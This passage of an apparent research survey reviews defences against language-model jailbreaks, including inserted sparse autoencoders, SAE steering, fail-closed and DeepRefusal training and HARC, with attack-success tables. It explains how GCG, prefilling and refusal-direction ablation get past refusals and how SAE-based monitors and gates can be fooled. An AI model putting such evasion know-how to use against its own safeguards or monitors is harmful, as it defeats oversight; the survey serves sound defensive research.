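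The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to plain requests and under GCG attack. Transferred attack strings were made for the undefended model, and targeted ones were made for the model with the SAE.

| Model | Undefended, plain request | Undefended, GCG | With SAE, plain request | With SAE, transferred GCG | With SAE, targeted GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
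| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On the two Llama models with SAEs, attacks with targeted strings succeeded less often than attacks with no string. A real attacker would leave such a string off, so these results make the defence look stronger than it is. If the attacker uses whichever of the three options works best on each model, the median success rate is 25% with an SAE and 53% for the undefended models. That is still a large reduction, but smaller than in the headline figures.

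The BEAST result is much weaker evidence about the defence because the attack did worse than plain requests even on undefended models. Its median success rate there was 19.35%, compared with 25.6% for plain requests.

Saiyed and colleagues also tried 1,500 jailbreak prompts from existing collections. The SAEs reduced the average share of harmful answers from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one classifier, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. A search for typical refusal phrases showed no increase in refusals.

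### Sparser codes and earlier layers

In Gemma 9B, the researchers varied how many SAE features were active on each token and tested strings made for the undefended model:

| Average number of active features | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of transferred attacks | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

This is the clearest evidence that sparsity itself matters. But the least sparse SAE still reduced attack success from 77.3% to 21.2%, so most of the protection did not require a very sparse code. In Llama 8B, success rose from 0.5% with 32 or 64 active features to 2.3% with 128 or 256, a difference of about four requests. The main experiment used a different SAE at the same layer of that model, and 22.5% of transferred attacks succeeded, so other properties of an SAE must matter too.

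Saiyed and colleagues tested different levels of sparsity only against transferred attacks, so their results do not show whether a sparser code would also stop an attacker who targets the defended model.

The choice of layer had an even larger effect. In Gemma 9B, transferred attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. Two other models showed a broadly similar pattern, although in Qwen the earliest layer tested gave little protection:

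| Layer with the SAE | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (58.8% undefended) | 31.6% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 16.2% | 32.4% | 59.6% | 53.7% |

The researchers recommend intermediate layers as a compromise between robustness and clean performance, by which they mean how often the model answers harmful requests when nobody attacks it. With an SAE at layer 5 of Gemma 9B, this rate was 12.2%, compared with 1.8% at the middle layer in the main experiment. At layer 27 of Llama 8B, it was 23.9%. The researchers did not test the models on ordinary tasks such as answering factual questions or following instructions, so the effect on usefulness is unknown at every layer.

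### Is it a bottleneck?

Saiyed and colleagues suggest that the SAE acts as a bottleneck. If every activation has to pass through a sparse code, an attacker has fewer directions in which to push the model. Neither of the two measurements they offer as evidence strongly supports this.

With the SAE in place, the gradients that GCG follows were concentrated in slightly fewer directions in Llama 8B (an effective number of 1.72 instead of 1.88). Gemma 9B showed no significant change (1.84 and 1.85), although the SAE blocked most transferred attacks there too.

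Second, adversarial strings tend to activate the same SAE features, but only slightly more than random texts do. On average, two adversarial strings shared 36% of the features that either activated, compared with 33% for two random texts and 9% for an adversarial string and a random text. This overlap is weak evidence that attacks depend on a special set of features.

A simpler explanation is that reconstruction errors damage the model. Averaged over the six models, harmful answers to plain requests fell from 30.9% to 16.0% with the SAE inserted, even though that test had no attacker for a bottleneck to constrain. In Mistral, targeted strings did not raise the success rate above that of plain requests. Damage could also explain the results on existing jailbreak prompts, since less competent answers could look less harmful to a classifier even if the model refused no more often. Sparser SAEs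 usually reconstruct activations less accurately, so damage could explain the effect of sparsity as well. However, Llama 8B answered more plain harmful requests with the SAE inserted, so the damage may sometimes weaken refusal instead. Ordinary capability tests and a comparison with random errors of the same size would help to settle whether damage explains the results.

Because the SAE learned to reconstruct ordinary text, it might also discard the unusual activations that an adversarial string relies on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) supports this indirectly. In a small model trained on children's stories, putting a typo in every word increased the number of active SAE features by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks activated more features at the last token of the prompt than failed ones. An SAE that keeps only a few features would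 have to leave out more of the information in such inputs.

This explanation fits the Gemma 9B results well. Strings made for the undefended model mostly failed, especially with sparser SAEs, while an attacker who targeted the combined system could find strings that still worked after reconstruction. But Suresh and colleagues studied jailbreaks written in ordinary language, and the inserted SAEs gave much less protection against those. A direct test would compare the reconstruction error on plain requests with the error on the same requests plus an adversarial string.

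The last possibility is that the harmful strings still exist but are harder to find. Saiyed and colleagues rule out gradient masking because gradients pass through the SAE, but this isn't sufficient evidence, since gradients also passed through k-winners-take-all and misled the attacker. The published Gemma SAEs have a similar property, in that each feature stays at zero until its input crosses a threshold and then jumps to its full value.

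Several measurements suggest that adding the SAE made the search harder. GCG's loss, which the attacker tries to minimise, was 31% higher with the SAE in Llama 8B and 62% higher in Gemma 9B. In a test on 50 requests, the researchers tripled the length of the search against the Llama model with the SAE. The resulting strings succeeded 64% of the time on the undefended Llama, up from 24%, so the standard search had clearly stopped too early. The researchers do not give the success rate on the defended model, which matters most. They report that a longer search against the undefended models produced no better strings for the defended ones, but that search was still not run against the defended models themselves.

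Discarded activations probably explain much of why transferred attacks fail. The resistance to targeted attacks is harder to interpret, because the search for attacks was incomplete and nobody measured how much ability the models had lost. Under the checklist for sparse defences, the robustness claim still has to be tested with a stronger attack designed for the SAE.

### Steering with SAE features

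Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared a model's SAE features on a harmful request with its features on the same words inside a jailbreak. They used statistical tests to find the features that changed consistently between the two. Their defence shifts those features back towards their values for the plain request while the model writes its answer.

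Suppose that z is the SAE code for an activation vector h, and that s holds the average shift for each selected feature and zero for the rest. The defence adds αs to the code, where α sets the strength, and decodes the result with the SAE's decoder matrix W_dec and constant offset b_dec. It then adds back the part of h that the SAE had failed to reconstruct:

h′ = [W_dec(z + αs) + b_dec] + [h − W_dec z − b_dec] = h + αW_dec s

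Everything cancels except one fixed vector, αW_dec s. The later layers still receive all the original information, so there is no bottleneck. The SAE only helps choose the vector, and the model can run without the SAE.

Ordinary dense steering is a useful comparison because it also adds a fixed vector, but calculates it from the average difference in raw activations. Assogba and colleagues chose the vectors using five kinds of jailbreak, then tested both methods against other kinds, including an adaptive attack in which a second language model revises the prompt in response to the target's answers. The table shows safety scores under the adaptive attack, where 100 means no harmful content. In each case, they chose the strongest setting that kept losses in knowledge, instruction following and fluency within a limit.

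| Model | No defence | Dense, losses up to 10 points | SAE, losses up to 10 points | Dense, losses up to 25 points | SAE, losses up to 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

SAE steering did better on every model, but reaching high safety scores considerably weakened other abilities, mainly instruction following. On the other jailbreaks, the two methods were nearly tied on Gemma 9B when losses were limited to 10 points (70.5 against 70.1). Fine-tuning was sometimes better than either. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while an attacker disturbs its activations, gave Qwen a safety score of 79.5 with an average utility loss of 1.7 points. SAE steering scored 70.4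 with a loss of 5.3, although it used less training data.

These results suggest that SAE features help find a good steering direction, but they don't show that a sparse code is harder to attack. Among 13 SAEs for the Gemma models, neither sparsity nor reconstruction quality consistently predicted how well steering worked. The selected features were also not very interpretable. In Llama, the top 25 included one for legal limits on free speech, but also some whose descriptions mentioned health-conscious drinks and Java classes. All 25 were less active when a request was inside a jailbreak than when it was made plainly. The adaptive attack did not use gradients, so an attacker with access to the weights could well do better.

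Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its SAE features on successful jailbreaks resembled the average for failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts from the same collection, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of general knowledge and no increase in refusals of harmless requests. This is a better balance of robustness and usefulness than steering achieved, but the prompts were fixed in advance and none targeted the fine-tuned model.

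A fall in harmful answers can also come from a broken model. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, tested SAE steering on harmful requests disguised as legitimate tasks. They used a small Qwen model without chat training and sorted its answers into four groups:

| Steering method | Harmful | Refusal | Safe without refusing | Degenerate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
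| Earlier method that strengthens refusal features | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| Earlier method that selects features by correlation | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

The first of the earlier methods cut harmful answers by 25 points without producing any more refusals. Degenerate text replaced most of those answers. Judged by attack success rate alone, the method would have seemed to improve safety, and some results for inserted SAEs could be misleading in the same way.

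REINS suppresses features that support the harmful answer and strengthens those associated with refusal. When applied to every prompt, it lowered accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 50.0% to 45.4%. Ding and colleagues added a gate that turns steering on only if the prompt's SAE features resemble those of known harmful prompts. The gate restored accuracy to 49.9% with almost no loss of protection, but the defence now depends on reading the SAE features correctly.

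### How easily the readings change

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how stable sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are by changing or adding one token in texts of about 5 to 30 tokens. When a gradient-based search chose the token, only about 20% to 30% of the most active features stayed the same. The search could also nearly double the overlap between a text's most active features and those of an unrelated text. It succeeded in switching off a particular feature about 90% of the time, and it also worked on features with clear, consistent descriptions.

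The models' own activations seemed to keep the main meaning after the edits. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on these activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful. The share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the edits. For harmful prompts, it rose by 0 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

This comparison favours the probes, because the attacks targeted the SAE features. Attacks aimed at the probes might defeat them too. The probes also had to detect only one broad property, while the overlap measure counts every change among the top features. Some of those changes may be correct, since changing one word can alter the meaning of a short sentence.

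Replacing a word with a synonym changed about 30% of the top features, even though it should change the meaning very little. It did not switch any of the individually selected features on or off. A monitor that tracks a few strongly active features may therefore keep working under ordinary rewording but still fail against an attacker.

This fragility may arise partly because SAE features do not match the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. One common type explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the features. Another type recovered nearly all the known features in this simple setting, but only 43% in a harder one.

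Fragility may also come from the models themselves. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal in the Noise* that some patterns of interference between unrelated features in two small language models carry over to larger models.

### Why a monitor can fail when the model does not

An SAE can represent nearly the same activation with different features. Suppose that two dictionary directions are 20 degrees apart and that the SAE keeps only the stronger one. An activation vector of length 1 lies between them, 9 degrees from the first and 11 from the second, so the SAE activates the first feature at 0.99. A tiny change to the input then turns the vector 2 degrees toward the second direction, and the SAE activates only the second feature, also at 0.99. A monitor that tracks these features would show one concept replaced by another. But if a later layer reads the direction halfway between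 the two, it gets the same value both times, and the model behaves as before.

To succeed, a jailbreak has to get a signal through the SAE and all the later layers and make the model give a harmful answer. Changing the SAE's feature readings is not enough. An inserted SAE can make jailbreaks harder even if its individual features are unstable, so the results of Saiyed and colleagues do not contradict those of Li and colleagues. A lower attack success rate also does not imply that the features are reliable enough to monitor.

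How much an attacker gains by changing a feature's reading depends on how the developer uses that reading. A false reading wastes some of researchers' time if they only use the feature to form hypotheses about a model, but if the feature triggers a safeguard, as in the gate that Ding and colleagues added, an attacker may be able to keep the safeguard off. Ding and colleagues tested the gate on disguised requests, but not on requests designed to fool it.

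Inserting the SAE could help a monitor because the later layers then receive only the reconstruction, so any harmful signal they use must be somewhere in the SAE code. SAE steering instead adds the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct back into the model, and a monitor of SAE features can't detect a signal there. Even with an inserted SAE, the signal may be spread over features whose descriptions have nothing to do with harm. A probe that reads the whole reconstruction would be harder to evade by swapping one feature for a similar one, but it would lose much of the readability that made the SAE attractive.

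Developers should therefore compare an SAE monitor with a dense probe, which also tended to do better under ordinary distribution shift, and test both against attacks. The attacker should have to get a harmful answer and avoid detection with the same prompt. Li and colleagues required attacks only to change the SAE's reading, while Saiyed and colleagues required only a harmful answer. Doing both may be much harder than doing either alone, but these experiments do not show how much harder.

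## Language models trained to spread refusal over many components

An inserted SAE changes a model's activations but not its weights. Other defences retrain the model so that refusal no longer depends on a few internal components. Several of these methods made jailbreaks succeed much less often in published tests, though spreading refusal over more components can also make it more fragile. Part of the improvement could come from the extra training on refusals rather than from spreading refusal out.

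### How concentrated is refusal?

In many open models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in activation space. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in 13 open-weight chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and disabling it made them answer harmful ones, while their general abilities stayed intact.

Refusal is similarly concentrated in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked the heads of four chat models by how much they contributed along the refusal direction. Llama 3 gave detailed harmful answers after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads. In Llama 2, some heads ranked near the top for all 50 harmful requests tested, and jailbreak prompts reduced the combined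 contribution of the top eight heads.

Other researchers dispute that there is only one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "cones" of up to five dimensions in every model tested. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basic directions, with no negative weights. Adding any direction in the cone can trigger refusal, and removing it can disable refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that their directions typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

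These findings are compatible. If disabling one direction stops refusal, the model needs that direction to refuse, but other directions may also contribute. A five-dimensional cone may even make the model harder to defend, because an attacker can choose from many directions to disable instead of just one.

Refusal also seems to be concentrated at certain depths. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair, copying all the weights of the MLP layers (which process each position separately) restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on three test sets, while copying the attention weights restored only 5, 2 and 10. When they added MLP layers in blocks of four, layers 8 to 11 helped most in all six searches, but adding further blocks sometimes reduced refusals. This is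 compatible with the result on attention heads, because disabling a component tests whether it is necessary for refusal, while copying one tests whether it is enough to restore refusal.

One reason for the concentration may be that refusals in training data tend to start with the same words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, points out that each example pushes the model's activations towards the direction that makes its first token more likely. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", the pushes largely agree. Labunets measures this with the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For the matrix that records the first token of each refusal, this works out to

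stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common first token).

One measure of how varied a model's refusals are is 1 divided by the share that begin with the most common opening. This is 1 if all refusals start the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common, but only about 1.4 if one opening accounts for 70%. In experiments on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, more varied openings raised the stable rank of the changes inside the model and made refusal harder to disable through a single direction.

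### Spread codes and redundant codes

Spreading refusal over several components does not necessarily protect it. Suppose, for example, a model has three detectors of harmful requests. An AND circuit refuses only if all three fire, and an OR circuit refuses if at least one fires. In the table, a jailbreak silences each detector half the time, independently of the others, and each detector wrongly fires on 2% of harmless requests.

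| Circuit | Detectors it can lose | Jailbreak success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| AND of three | 0 | 87.5% | 0.0008% |
| At least two of three | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| OR of three | 2 | 12.5% | 5.9% |

The AND circuit spreads refusal over three components and is easier to jailbreak than a single detector. The OR circuit is redundant, but it refuses more harmless requests. Its advantage also depends on the detectors failing separately. If all three always fail together, every circuit in the table fails half the time.

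A network can implement either circuit by summing the detectors' signals and comparing the sum with a threshold. If each detector contributes 1, a threshold of 2.5 gives an AND circuit and 0.5 gives an OR circuit. With the high threshold, strengthening any one signal enough triggers refusal, and removing any one prevents it. Directions in a refusal cone behave the same way.

### Fail-closed alignment

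Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that existing models already represent refusal with several features but do not use them as backups. Four open models gave harmful answers to at most 2.5% of plain harmful requests. Disabling one refusal direction raised this rate to between 52% and 92.5%, averaged over two ways of finding the direction. Six kinds of jailbreak also reduced the refusal direction's activity by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open" because losing part of the safety mechanism leads to compliance.

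Their "fail-closed" training tries to build working backups over ten rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a direction that the current model's refusals depend on.
2. Block that direction, and all those from earlier rounds, whenever the model processes a harmful training request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

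The loss for the third step is

−log p(refusal | harmful request, known directions blocked) + λ KL(original ‖ trained, on harmless requests).

The KL term measures how much the trained model's token predictions differ from the original model's. Since the blocked directions cannot help lower the first term, the model has to learn to refuse without them.

The table shows the average success of six jailbreak attacks, along with compliance on 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

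| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Attack success fell by between 90.3% and 97.3%, to an average of 1.6% across the five models. Four other training methods averaged between 2.1% and 11.1%. The fail-closed models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, against 70.5% to 77.8% for the other methods. The 88.5% is the average of two test sets, 97.5% on ordinary requests and 79.6% on harmless requests that look harmful. The original models complied with 92.4% of the harmless requests that look harmful, so the method makes models more cautious, though less so than the other methods do. The fail-closed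 training data included 200 requests from the same collection as the 50 test requests, which probably helped.

To test whether the new refusal mechanisms were redundant, Coalson and Hong disabled all ten known directions in Llama 3. Harmful answers to plain requests rose only from 0% to 1%. For comparison, they used a model trained with only the newest direction blocked in each round. It had also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but disabling all ten raised harmful answers to 97%. In the toy circuit's terms, this model had learned a spread code without redundancy.

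This comparison favours the full method, which trained the model for exactly that situation. A fairer test is to search the finished model for a new direction. Disabling one such direction led to harmful answers 2.5% of the time on average across four models, but a direction found by optimisation raised the rate to 17% in Llama 3. There also seem to be fewer than ten backups, since only three of the ten directions could each make Llama 3 refuse more than 90% of harmless requests, and the last five were barely active on any prompt.

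The backups can also fail together if they all act mainly on the first few words of the model's answer. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes those words and the model continues from there. Fail-closed training reduced the average success of this attack from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama 3 it still worked at least 83.5% of the time. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a similar weakness at the start of the response in models where refusal was already spread over many directions and removing any single component did not disable it.

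### Random blocking during training

Huang and colleagues tried to spread refusal over more attention heads by switching off a random half of the heads in every layer while the model trained on harmful requests. They left all heads on for harmless requests. If refusal needed eight particular heads, all eight would be on in only one out of 256 training passes on harmful requests, so training strongly favors refusal that can also work through other heads. After training, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers disabled heads.

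Before the training, the strongest jailbreak tested worked every time on all four models. Afterwards, it worked at most 4% of the time, though another attack still succeeded 21% of the time on Qwen 2. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the rate of refusing harmless requests changed by at most 2.5 points. However, the main comparison is with the original models, so it does not show how much the same refusal training would have achieved with all attention heads switched on.

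*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, a method that works on directions instead of heads. It finds one refusal direction before training, then blocks that direction at random layers and positions during training, covering about a quarter of all places at the recommended setting. It also trains the model to refuse after an answer has begun with 20 to 25 harmful tokens. Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduces attack success by about 95% across four models.

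Raising the blocking probability in Llama 3 from 0 to 0.5 to 1 reduced the GCG attack's success rate from 50% to 2% to 0%, but increased refusals of harmless requests from 20% to 28.5% to 49.5%. At the recommended setting of 0.5, MMLU scores hardly changed, but a rating of conversation quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

DeepRefusal does not always produce a redundant code. After training, disabling the original refusal direction in Llama 2 no longer had any effect, but disabling a newly found one produced harmful answers 36.9% of the time. Refusal had partly moved to a different direction. Coalson and Hong saw the same problem with DeepRefusal on Llama 3, where disabling a newly found direction produced harmful answers 16% or 37.5% of the time, depending on how they found it.

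Three later papers, *Mask2Shield* (2026), *NeuronGuard* (2026) and *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026), apply the idea to single units. During training, all three switch off the units most responsible for refusal, so that the model has to refuse without them. *NeuronGuard* repeats the search for these units at regular intervals, because refusal might otherwise come to depend on a new small group. Models designed with explicit safety units could need similar backups for those units.

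### Linking the recognition of harm to refusal

The method in *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Chat models have separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, and jailbreaks exploit this separation. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts that gave the model a rule-breaking persona left the harm signal intact but suppressed refusal. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, did the reverse. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, suppressed both. With the first two attacks, both signals were strong while the model was writing its harmful answer, but this was too late to stop it.

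HARC trains the model to activate both directions on harmful requests. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, the added loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is the level that both should reach. With m = 0.3, a request with p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.05 adds 0.25 to the loss, all of it because the refusal signal is too weak. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive activity along either direction. Chua and colleagues apply the same losses to the model's activations while it reads the request and while it writes the answer.

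HARC reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. Average scores on general ability did not fall, and on one of two test sets the models refused fewer harmless requests (down from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama). CodeAttack's success rate fell less, from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34% on Qwen. HARC can only strengthen a signal that the model already produces, and the model produces little of it under CodeAttack.

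HARC is meant to work like an OR circuit, in which either signal is enough to trigger refusal. But the training also made the two directions more similar in the layers it targeted, which could make them easier to disable together. Chua and colleagues considered only attackers who write prompts, so their jailbreak tests do not show whether it did. They also found that an attacker who can retrain the model could undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples.

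Refusal and the recognition of harm may be hard to link completely. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, analyse small continuous changes to a model's input. Let g be the change that most strongly shifts the model from refusing to answering, and let U contain all the directions that affect whether it recognises the request as harmful. They study the remainder

r = g − (the part of g that lies in U).

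Unless r is zero, an attacker can weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Chen and colleagues prove that some standard parts of a language model contribute to r except under special conditions. The attention and MLP layers would have to cancel these contributions while still letting the model answer harmless requests, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The proof depends on assumptions about how models represent harm, and real attackers can only change whole tokens. Still, the result suggests that adding more harm detectors may not be enough if something unrelated to harm can influence refusal.

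### Redundancy or more safety training?

All these methods train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which could improve robustness even if the way the model represents refusal doesn't change. The most useful comparisons are therefore with models given ordinary training on the same data. The table gives attack success rates.

| Method and model | Attack | Original model | Ordinary training, same data | Full method |
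|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRefusal, Llama 3 8B | GCG | 24% | 50% | 2% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama 3 8B | CodeAttack | 87.1% | 46.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama 2 7B | CodeAttack | 49.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| DeepRefusal, Mistral 7B | CodeAttack | 86.5% | 92.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepRefusal, Gemma 7B | GCG | 46% | 2% | 0% |
| HARC, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of four | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| HARC, Qwen2.5 7B | Average of four | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |

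Extra training explains nearly all of the gain in some rows and none of it in others. On Llama 3, blocking the refusal direction lowered CodeAttack's success rate to 5.2%, from 58.8% with plain refusal training, even without training on answers that begin harmfully. Against GCG, blocking worked well only when combined with that training, and GCG still succeeded 50% of the time without it. In the HARC comparison, ordinary training achieved most of the reduction but made the model refuse far more harmless requests. It also lacked HARC's KL term, which keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's, so HARC's coupling of the two directions may not be what prevented over-refusal.

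For fail-closed training, the nearest equivalent is the version that blocked only the newest direction. On Gemma 2 2B, four attacks succeeded an average of 54.8% of the time against the original model and about 1.7% after the full method. The reduced version had about five times that rate, or roughly 8%. Most of the improvement therefore did not require blocking all the earlier directions, although blocking them prevented most of the remaining successful attacks.

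Models can also resist jailbreaks without redundancy. In Coalson and Hong's tests, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 2.1% of the time against models given latent adversarial training (LAT), close to the 1.6% for fail-closed training. Yet when a single direction was disabled, the LAT version of Llama 3 gave harmful answers 37.5% of the time, and the LAT version of Gemma 2 2B did so 46.8% of the time. Both models still depended heavily on one direction, but the jailbreaks rarely suppressed it.

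Blocking directions during training resembles adversarial training, because the model is trained to refuse while its internal signals are disturbed. This could make refusal stronger as well as more redundant. To separate the two effects, researchers could disable the backups in a fail-closed model one at a time and repeat the jailbreaks. If redundancy provides the protection, jailbreaks should become easier as each backup is disabled, even while the model still refuses plain harmful requests.

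### Attacks designed for the defence

Coalson and Hong ran three of their six attacks, including GCG, directly against each defended model, which is a better test than reusing old prompts. They also tried 7,200 random variations of each harmful request on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 2B. At least one variation worked for 14% of requests on Llama 2, down from 98%, and for 12% on Gemma 2 2B, down from 82%. None of these attacks was designed to suppress several refusal mechanisms at once. Chua and colleagues say they did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC.

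Related defences have weakened under such tests. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that a method that trains models against simulated removal of refusal still failed 49% to 68% of the time against variants of that attack. Another defence planted a decoy signal to mislead attackers, but they regained a 65% success rate by estimating the refusal direction again.

*Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) reports attacks optimised separately against each model. ReFAT, a forerunner of DeepRefusal, kept refusal above the study's 30% threshold in every test, but the model also refused 18% to 26% of harmless requests. A defence that trains the model to match target activations did worse. In one test, the model with this defence refused 22% of harmful requests, while the model without it refused 31%.

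### Variation between training runs

Two models can also differ in robustness by chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 1-billion-parameter models from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. They measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on each model.

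Two copies of the same pretrained model were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for separate pretraining runs on the same data, not much higher than the 0.779 for runs on different data. Even when a run was repeated with the same random seed, the correlation was only 0.844, so tiny numerical differences during training seem to be enough to change a model's weaknesses. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a model from another pretraining run on the same data only 27% of the time.

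These results matter less for comparisons before and after a defence, where both models share a pretraining run. The large reductions that Coalson and Hong found in five different models are unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences between defences could be. The gap between fail-closed training and LAT was 0.44 percentage points. Its 95% interval just includes zero, and reflects uncertainty from the choice of test prompts but not from retraining the models. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the order of the safety training examples accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, though those models were much easier to jailbreak than the defended ones.

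Few studies of these defences repeat their experiments. Of the seven earlier defences that *INSEP* (2026) compares, only the DeepRefusal paper reports repeated runs, and only for the GCG attack on one model. In those three runs, GCG succeeded 3% of the time on average with DeepRefusal and 50% with ordinary training on the same data, a difference far larger than the variation between runs. Chua and colleagues trained HARC three times and found little variation. A stronger test would start from several pretraining runs, train each resulting model on the same safety data with and without blocking, and attack every version separately.

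## Models trained to have readable internals, and what is known of their safety

The defences in the previous section spread refusal over more components. Training a model to be readable tends to do the opposite, because a function is easiest to read when it occupies a few components that do little else. "Readable" here refers to the model's activations and circuits, not its written reasoning. Researchers have measured these models' readability much more thoroughly than their resistance to attacks.

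### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at most points in the network. A unit with few connections cannot combine many signals, and spreading a concept over many units would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

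To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while keeping the error below a set level, replacing each removed component's activation with its average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same overall loss.

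The quotation mark circuit is small enough to describe in full. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. The description leaves out the other 32, through which unusual text might still affect the circuit.

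Of the six kinds of sparsity, this training directly changes weight sparsity and, mildly, the number of units active on each input. It also makes each task depend on fewer components. Gao and colleagues did not measure overlap between feature directions. They report that some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other uses, though less so than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Hardware is part of the reason, since an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on irregular ones. Larger sparse models were more capable and more readable, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November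 2026, reports that the heavy computation and the limit on size both remain.

### Reading a dense model through a sparse one

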